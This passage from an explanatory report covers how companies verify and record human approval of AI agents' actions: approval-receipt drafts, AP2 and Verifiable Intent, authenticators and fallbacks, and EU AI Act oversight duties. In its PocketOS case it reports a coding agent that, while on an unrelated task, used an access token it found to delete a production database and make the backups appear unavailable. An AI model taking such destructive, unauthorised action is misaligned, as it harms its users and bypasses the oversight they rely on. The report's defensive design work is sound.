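The receipts draft defines evidence much like the sample record above, with the approver's signature, the policy, the refusals and the log. It also requires each company to declare how strictly it enforces approvals. In the strongest arrangement, the system that performs the action checks the approval and does not act without one. In a weaker one, software between the agent and the credential does the check, and someone who controls that software can bypass it. In the weakest, actions run whether or not they are approved, and the receipts are only for audit. This declaration would help buyers of approval products even if the rest of the draft were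 not adopted.

Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, finds eleven documents on other people's formats that reserve a place for human approval without defining what belongs there. His main rule is that a field containing only the statement "a human approved" doesn't count. The field must hold the signed approval or its hash, and the approval must be for the recorded action.

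He also treats a signed refusal as evidence, whereas a missing approval proves nothing by itself. A company whose policy requires approval must still block the action if approval is missing. If an investigator needs to show that no approval existed, the draft allows a signed statement that somebody searched named sources at a stated time and found none. This is more careful than the usual claim that "there was no approval", which nobody can prove.

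Both are individual drafts from July 2026, not IETF standards, and they expire in January 2027 unless Schrock renews them. The software is also unfinished. Schrock says the reference implementation doesn't yet exercise three of his requirements, including the stricter treatment of lists of approvers. His three verification programs agree, but they come from a single code repository. Another organisation, COSA, started an independent version in July.

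#### AP2 and Verifiable Intent

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases made by AI agents. When a customer's agent finds something to buy, the merchant signs a description of the purchase, called the checkout. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, two signed documents called mandates then authorise the purchase. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both contain or refer to a hash of the checkout, so neither is valid for a different purchase. The merchant and the payment processor each return a receipt.

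The mandates are evidence of different things depending on whether the customer was present for the purchase. If so, the customer sees the finished purchase and approves it. Otherwise, the customer approves limits in advance in an "open" mandate, which gives the agent standing permission to sign a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase later. Anyone reading the record afterwards should check whether the agent signed the closed mandate before concluding that a person chose that item at that price.

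AP2 sensibly requires the customer's approval to happen on a screen that doesn't depend on a language model, but elsewhere it relies too much on trust. To stop an agent using one open mandate for several purchases, it forbids the agent to present another until the previous one has been rejected. But AP2 itself treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the payment company should keep its own count. AP2 also describes checked mandates as evidence of what the user "saw", but they are evidence only of what somebody signed, because what the user saw depends on the screen.

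AP2 wouldn't cover the EUR 48,000 payment as it stands, because a supplier's emailed invoice isn't a checkout with the merchant's signature.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, focuses on evidence. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder, their instructions and the resulting purchase. The technical summary on Ecosyste.ms describes a chain of signed credentials from the card's provider to the user and from the user to the agent. When the agent buys, software checks limits on the amount, payee and merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. If a customer asks for a blue jacket and the agent buys a red one from the right shop at the right price, the record may help the customer complain, but it wouldn't have stopped the purchase.

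Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how people create and share their consent, while Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. The two overlap, because AP2's mandates are also intended as evidence in disputes.

Fourez says that the record lets everyone resolve disputes quickly and fairly. The specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, and AP2 leaves out the details of disputes and how long anyone must keep the mandates. Good evidence may help someone win a dispute, but it doesn't set the rules on who bears the loss. Biometric Update reports that the payments lawyer Rinearson told the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference that people's legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, and that long-term trust would need regulation.

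#### The FIDO working groups

AP2 and Verifiable Intent have been contributed to the FIDO Alliance. In April 2026, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two strands of work. The new Agentic Authentication group, mentioned earlier in relation to passkeys, deals with how people delegate actions to agents and how services can tell people from agents. The existing Payments group, whose chairs are from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for purchases by agents and will build on AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

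The main card networks, Google, OpenAI and Amazon help lead these groups, so whatever the groups publish has a good chance of being widely used. But the contributions are still under review, and the final specifications may differ from them. A company that adopts AP2 now will probably have to change its software later.

#### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a separate program that holds an agent's keys in secure hardware and signs each request to an outside service. A person first uses a passkey to sign a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The authenticator refuses any request outside the mandate.

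Every signed request includes two flags. One means that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other means that a human approved this specific action. Both flags would be useful in any approval record, because they keep an earlier delegation from being mistaken for a present approval. When the second flag is on, the request also includes that person's signature, so the service doesn't have to rely on the flag.

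The authenticator writes a log entry whenever it signs or refuses a request. It sends the latest hash of its log with each request, so every service the agent uses holds some outside evidence of the log's contents. The authenticator also sends a regular signed signal to show that it is running, and an administrator who switches it off leaves a gap in that signal. Entries for actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, come from the agent's own software, and the log labels them as coming from there.

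Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements. The paper is worth reading for its ideas, but companies have nothing to install yet.

| Proposal | What it would record | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization receipts | A named person's signature for one action | Individual IETF draft with a partial implementation |
| Human-authorisation evidence | A link from other records to that signature | Individual IETF draft, first version |
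| AP2 | What an agent may buy and how it may pay | Published as version 0.2, under review at FIDO |
| Verifiable Intent | What a cardholder authorised | Published with an initial implementation, under review at FIDO |
| FIDO specifications | Delegation to agents and purchases by them | In development |
| Agent Authenticator | Each request an agent signs, and its human mandate | Design only |

### What the records reveal

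The sample record shows when the finance manager opened a request and how long they took. A year of such entries would show when the manager starts work, how fast they read, how often they refuse and perhaps when they are on holiday. The company has a good reason to look for tired approvers in this data, but if it also ranks people by speed, they will read less and their approvals will become worse evidence. It would be better to restrict access to individual timings and give managers only team averages.

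The action may contain personal data about other people, such as a customer's address or an employee's salary. The contents of the agent's explanation are harder to predict, and Schrock warns that free text from an agent can carry fragments of its instructions or details about a counterparty into records that last for years. Recording the name of the rule that triggered the request often makes the explanation unnecessary. But if the approver saw an explanation, the company needs to keep it, because it may have influenced the decision.

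#### Keeping and deleting

Some parts of a record can be deleted sooner than others. The company needs the payment, the decision and the signature for as long as somebody might dispute them, but the record of how long the manager spent reading may stop being useful after a few months. Storing details like reading time separately from the main entry makes them easier to delete.

A builder can let people delete their personal data without breaking the hash chain, which is meant to make missing data obvious. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' actions on a separate machine, keeps personal data encrypted and clears it on request but leaves the row in place, so the chain stays intact. Chaining hashes of the personal details instead of the details themselves has the same effect.

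A hash of a name or an account number isn't anonymous, though, because someone can hash every likely value and look for a match. The builder should add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing, and delete the salt along with the data. The company can then no longer use this entry to prove whom it paid, so it first has to decide that the period for disputes is over.

#### Showing only part of a record

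The bank may need to know that an authorised person approved EUR 48,000 to a particular account. It doesn't need the manager's staff number. AP2 and Verifiable Intent deal with this through selective disclosure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The issuer adds a different salt to each field and hashes it.
2. The issuer signs the list of hashes.
3. The holder shows the recipient the signed list, along with the fields it needs and their salts.
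4. The recipient hashes those fields and checks that the results are on the list.

The recipient can't read the other fields or guess them from their hashes. An article excerpted by the FIDO Alliance says that under Verifiable Intent no single participant sees the full record. That is good for shoppers, but someone has to bring the parts together in a dispute, so the company should know in advance who holds each part.

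Schrock's second draft lets a record include only the hash of the approval, so the approver's name stays private until somebody needs it. Until then, a recipient whose policy requires approval has to treat the action as unapproved.

#### Linking one person across services

Hiding the manager's name doesn't help much if every recipient sees the same public key. Two banks could compare keys and learn that one person approves payments at both. Ordinary passkeys avoid this by using a different key for each site. Attestation can bring the problem back. Ganesan notes that evidence about a device's hardware may let services recognise the same device. He suggests sending only a general level of protection, which he considers a partial answer.

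The company's own auditor, by contrast, needs to recognise the same approver every time. The company can keep one consistent identity for each approver in its own records and give outsiders a separate key or pseudonym, as long as it records which approver each key or pseudonym belongs to.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging and human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants is very likely high-risk under the Act, and a system that uses approval records to judge how well employees work might be too. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably isn't.

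| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | The provider | People must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes disregarding its output and stopping it |
| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system in its work | Competent people must oversee the system, and the deployer must monitor it and keep its logs |

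An approval gate can help satisfy Article 14, but a "refuse" button alone is not enough. Under the article, the people in charge should also understand the system's limits and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Article 26 matters most to a company that buys an agent. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's copy of the article. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a company whose supplier hosts the agent should make sure it can obtain the logs.

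The summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that employers who use a high-risk system in the workplace must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Deployers must also tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

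Companies can use the extra time to check whether their records would be accepted as proof of human oversight. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that companies tend to offer an organisational chart. It would rather see a named reviewer, what that person may decide, when they step in, whom they turn to, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It also says that many companies have a policy on keeping logs but can't show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can test this by picking an approval from seven months ago and asking a colleague outside IT to retrieve the record, verify the signature and explain what the approver saw.

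## Choosing and combining the methods

The table shows what each method can establish once the company has enrolled its approvers properly. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on the implementation.

| Method | Names a person | Shows presence | Phishing-resistant | Can bind to the action | Outsiders can check it | Works offline | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code (TOTP) | Yes | Yes* | No | In the gate's records* | No | Yes | Phone |
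| Signed webhook | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | In the message* | No, with a shared secret | No | None of its own |
| CIBA push | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | In the request to the provider* | The provider's statement only | No | Usually a phone |
| Synced passkey | Yes | Yes* | Yes | In the signature* | Yes* | Yes* | Phone or computer |
| Hardware key | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the signature* | Yes* | Yes | A key and a spare |
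| Biometric with liveness | Yes* | Yes* | Yes* | In the service's report* | The service's statement only | No | A camera the agent can't control |
| Proof of personhood | No | Yes* | Yes* | In the proof* | Uniqueness only | No | Phone, and an Orb visit for World ID's highest level |

The webhook row is mostly asterisks because a webhook only delivers the approver's answer, and that answer is only as trustworthy as the sign-in required to give it. "Works offline" means that the device producing the proof needs no connection. The approver still needs a connection to read the request, perhaps on another device.

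There is no column for authority or understanding, because none of the methods establishes either.

### A selection procedure

A company can choose a method in four steps:

1. Write down which claims the approval must prove, and to whom.
2. Choose the cheapest authenticator that proves those claims.
3. Choose the channel that carries the request to the approver and the answer back.
4. Choose the fallback for days when the authenticator isn't available.

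The audience identified in the first step can rule out some methods. A developer working alone only needs to be sure that the agent didn't approve its own action. A company may also have to convince an auditor or a bank. In that case, one-time codes can't be the main evidence, because the company could have calculated them itself.

A one-time code is enough to authenticate the approver if only the company relies on the approval and the possible loss is small. If a thief could profit from tricking the approver, or an outsider has to check the approval, the company needs a passkey that signs the action digest. A hardware key is the better kind of passkey if the company wants to know that no copy of the private key exists. If approvers might lend each other their keys and PINs, the company can add a face check against the named approver. Proof of personhood is suitable only when it doesn't matter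 which person approves the action.

The channel depends mainly on where the approver is. Someone already working with the agent can open the approval page on their phone. An approver in another department needs an email or chat message that links to the page, or a CIBA request from the company's identity provider.

AWS suggests one reviewer for low-risk changes. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, it leaves companies to choose between one reviewer, several reviewers and out-of-band approval. The last two address different risks, so a large payment probably needs both a second reviewer, who may catch the first one's mistake, and an out-of-band channel, which keeps the agent away from the reviewers' answers.

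### How long the methods take and how often they fail

Speed is a poor reason for choosing one method over another. In *A Usability Study of Five Two-Factor Authentication Methods* (Reese, Smith and colleagues, 2019), 12 students per method logged in to a simulated bank almost daily for two weeks. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed 16,851 push approvals at a Californian university. The passkey figure comes from the FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025), which surveyed nine of the alliance's own members, including Amazon and Google.

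| Method | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Push notification | 6.9 seconds (median) | Prapty and Tsudik |
| Push notification | 11.8 seconds (median) | Reese and colleagues |
| Passkey | 8.5 seconds (average) | FIDO Alliance |
| Hardware key | 9.1 seconds (median) | Reese and colleagues |
| One-time code | 15.1 seconds (median) | Reese and colleagues |
| Printed backup code | 17.2 seconds (median) | Reese and colleagues |
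| Face check with liveness | 15 seconds | Assumed |
| Proof of personhood | 20 seconds | Assumed |

All the measured times are for logging in, so they don't include reading an approval request. In the study by Reese and colleagues, a hardware key was six seconds faster than a one-time code. An approver with eight requests a day would save 48 seconds by using the key, but reading those requests carefully takes over four minutes.

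Failures matter more, because each one may send the approver to the fallback. Prapty and Tsudik found that 4.35% of log-ins failed because the person didn't complete the push step. At that rate, an approver handling eight requests a day would have about 87 such failures a year, though a second attempt would often work. In the study by Reese and colleagues, 8 of the 12 people using one-time codes had trouble typing a code before it expired. About a third of all participants mentioned times when they didn't have their phone, key or printed codes with them.

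The FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, reports that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeed, compared with 63% for other methods. The comparison covers more than authenticator apps. For sign-in times, for instance, the alliance lists the other methods as email verification, text-message codes and social logins.

Passkey success rates also depend on the device. Corbado's *Passkey Authentication Success Rate*, a benchmark from a passkey vendor, gives success rates of 95–99% on a device that has been used before and 55–70% on an unfamiliar desktop computer. A company can largely avoid the lower range by enrolling each approver on the devices they will use.

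### Why the fallback sets the real strength

Suppose the approval page asks the finance manager for a hardware key but also offers an "Email me a link instead" option. An attacker can choose that option on any day, so it is no safer if the manager uses it only twice a year.

Suppose 1 attacker in 1,000 can get past the key and 1 in 20 can read the manager's email. With both routes open, about 1 attacker in 20 gets through, so approval is only about as secure as the email account, even though the company has paid for hardware keys.

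The best fallback is therefore another authenticator of the same strength, such as the spare key the manager registered at enrolment. Another good fallback is a different person, usually the deputy in a company. Waiting is also an option, and it works well for most supplier payments.

If the company wants a weaker fallback, it should restrict what that method can approve. A one-time code might release payments of up to EUR 500 a day to known accounts while the manager waits for a new key. The limit caps what a thief can steal through the fallback, so the security of the EUR 48,000 payment no longer depends on the weaker method.

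The gate itself has to enforce the limit. If the approval page only hides the weaker option for large payments, a program could still send a code directly to the gate. To check its fallbacks, a company can set up a practice payment and have a tester pretend to have lost their key, then try every alternative the page and the help desk offer. The company should judge its gate by the easiest route that works.

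### Combinations that help

A callback can carry a decision that the approver's passkey has signed. The body might look like this, with the long values left out:

```
{"request":"REQ-8842","decision":"approved","client_data":"(text)","authenticator_data":"(text)","signature":"(text)"}
```

The gate checks the webhook's signature, then the passkey signature against the action digest it stored. Someone who steals the webhook secret can't forge an approval, only a refusal, which only delays a payment. An attacker who took over the approval application could still show the manager a false screen and collect a real signature, so the company has to protect the application as carefully as the gate.

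CIBA also works well with a hardware key, as in the joint IBM, Auth0 and Yubico design that Kaul, of IBM Consulting, helped describe. CIBA gets the request to the right person wherever they are, and the key adds resistance to phishing, provided it signs the transfer.

Another useful combination is proof that a person approved an action and a check on what the agent may do. *Yubico & Delinea link AI actions to human approval* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an integration that combines hardware-key approval with Delinea's permission checks while the agent is running. The description comes from the two vendors, but the idea is sound because a signature doesn't prove that the approver's authority is current.

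A personhood credential on a phone is weak evidence of who is holding the phone now, so it makes sense to add a liveness check. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes new World tools for banks that combine the two. A company's approval system would still need a way to identify the person by name.

### Combinations that add little

Two factors on one device often fail together. Suppose the finance manager approves payments with a push notification and then types a one-time code from an app on the same phone. Anyone holding the unlocked phone can do both, so the code adds 15 seconds to each request but little security.

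The same problem arises when a password manager on the laptop stores the approving manager's password, one-time codes and passkey. An agent that can operate the laptop may be able to reach all three. An emailed link adds no security to a sign-in on the same laptop if the mailbox is already open there.

A PIN on a hardware key does add protection against theft, even though the approver types it into the same computer. The approver memorizes the PIN, so a thief who takes the key doesn't get it. The company can drop any step that doesn't require an attacker to obtain something more.

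### When a second approver is worth more than a stronger authenticator

A stronger authenticator does not stop the real finance manager from approving a bad payment, which is what the thief in the EUR 48,000 example hopes will happen.

Suppose 100 bad payments reach an approver who catches 60 of them, the rate at which people blocked unwanted actions in Yan's study. The other 40 go through whether the company uses one-time codes or hardware keys. A second, equally careful approver who checks independently would catch 60% of those, leaving 16.

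Real approvers are rarely that independent. They see the same screen and the same invoice, and each may assume that the other has checked. If the second approver copies the first in half the cases, 28 bad payments get through instead of 16. If the second always copies the first, the second approval adds delay but no protection. AWS recommends several reviewers for some actions but doesn't cite evidence on how many more mistakes they catch.

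The company can make the two checks more independent by giving each approver a different task and hiding each answer from the other approver until both have responded. If a supplier's account has changed, the finance manager could phone the supplier on the number in the company's records, while the purchasing manager asks their own contact there. A thief would then have to fool both managers through separate channels.

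Requiring a second approver is also a better investment than hardware keys when the company worries about a dishonest approver, because with hardware keys one person can still release the money alone.

A stronger authenticator helps more than a second approver when an attacker could impersonate both approvers in the same way. If both use one-time codes, one convincing fake page might capture both codes. If both sign in through the same identity provider, one administrator might be able to reset both accounts. In either case, the company should strengthen the authenticator before it adds approvers. A stronger authenticator is also the only option for someone who works alone.

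### A lone developer and a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated task when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call Railway's deletion command. The token gave access to the whole account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions made by a program took effect immediately.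 Railway says it has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to deletions made by programs.

No authenticator would have stopped this agent, because nothing required it to ask for approval. Before choosing an approval method, a lone developer should therefore give the agent a token that works only in a test environment and keep production tokens off the computer where the agent runs.

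The developer can then delete a production database by hand in the rare cases where that is necessary. The agent proposes the deletion, and the developer opens the hosting company's dashboard on a phone, checks the database's name and environment, and signs in with a passkey. The developer doesn't need signed records because no outside party has to be convinced. If such deletions come up every week, it is worth building a small gate that shows the same details on the phone and has the passkey sign them.

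This costs nothing if the developer already has a suitable phone. A spare hardware key is worth buying because a lone developer has no one else to approve actions. It might cost EUR 50 (all prices and wages in these cases are assumed). Approval takes roughly 42 seconds, with 33 spent reading the request and 9 using the passkey.

The 48-hour window for undoing a deletion probably protects the developer more than the passkey does, because it also covers deletions the developer approved by mistake. The developer should also keep a separate backup in an account that none of the agent's tokens can access. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command also made PocketOS's backups appear unavailable.

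### The EUR 48,000 payment

For this payment, the company must prove to its auditor, and perhaps to its bank, that two named people with sufficient authority approved sending this amount to this account. That calls for passkey signatures over the action digest, and hardware keys with PINs are a sensible choice for a payment of this size.

The gate emails both approvers a link to the approval page, and each reads the request and signs on a computer that the agent can't control. A push notification would add little, since the payment can wait until the next day. The company enrols three people, any two of whom can approve, and gives each a spare key. It offers no weaker method for payments of this size, so if two approvers aren't available, the payment waits.

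The table gives the yearly cost if 200 payments are large and unusual enough to need this treatment. All the figures are assumptions, including the staff cost of EUR 60 an hour, except the 42 seconds for reading and signing.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Six hardware keys at EUR 50 each, replaced every five years | EUR 60 |
| Reading and signing, 42 seconds for each of two approvers | EUR 280 |
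| The finance manager's call to the supplier, 10 minutes | EUR 2,000 |
| The purchasing manager's own check, 5 minutes | EUR 1,000 |
| Total | EUR 3,340 |

The keys account for less than 2% of the total, so economizing on them would save little. The second approver costs about EUR 1,160 a year, including keys, and pays for itself by preventing one loss of EUR 48,000 in about 40 years.

The two approvers can work at the same time, so the payment waits only for the slower one. The wait might be as short as 15 minutes or last until the next working day. A company that can't manage the calls for all 200 payments should raise the threshold for requiring two approvers, because a second approver who only presses the button is less work but may catch nothing.

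### One agent booking per person

Suppose a public service offers scarce appointments, such as driving tests, and lets people's agents book them. It wants each person to hold only one booking at a time, however many agents they run. The service has to check that each booking belongs to a different person, but it doesn't have to prove this to anyone else.

Proof of personhood can do this counting. Exa's *World AgentKit* describes how Exa already uses it to apply the free allowance of 100 searches a month described earlier. Exa converts each agent's digital wallet into an anonymous identifier for the person behind it, so two agents with the same owner share one allowance. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports a similar result from World's sale of 500 hats, where buyers who created extra agents could still get only one hat each.

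Two details of Exa's system would cause problems in a booking service, though. Exa counts its two kinds of request separately, so a person gets 100 of each. A booking service that counted separately at each test centre would let one person book at all of them. Exa also lets an agent pay for a search when it has no World ID or has used up its allowance. That is reasonable for a search company, but a booking service with the same fallback would sell extra appointments to anyone who could pay.

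A public service also can't turn away people who lack a World ID, so it would need another route, such as a desk where staff check identity documents. But the service can't match an anonymous proof to the desk's list of names, so one person could book twice, once by each route.

The better choice is to count bookings against a register that the service already keeps. For driving tests, that could be the list of licence numbers. The process might work as follows:

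1. The agent finds an appointment, and the service holds it for ten minutes.
2. The service sends the person a link through the contact details on the register.
3. The person reads the place, date and time, and approves the booking with a passkey linked to their licence number.
4. The service confirms the booking if that licence number has no other booking.

The limit of one should also apply to held appointments. Otherwise, an agent could block fifty of them for ten minutes at a time. Desk staff use the same register, so the fallback doesn't create a second allowance.

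The passkey step takes about nine seconds, but people who book once a year will often be on an unfamiliar computer. If we assume this is the case for 30,000 of 100,000 yearly bookings, Corbado's range implies that 9,000 to 13,500 of those passkey attempts will fail. Most people whose attempt fails could try again on their phone. If a quarter called the service instead, for ten minutes each, the calls would cost EUR 11,000 to EUR 17,000 a year at an assumed EUR 30 an hour.

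Proof of personhood would be a better choice for a service that has no register and doesn't want one, such as an anonymous counselling line. The service could reserve a fixed share of its appointments, perhaps half at first, for people without a World ID. Some people might still book twice, but their extra appointments would come only from that share.
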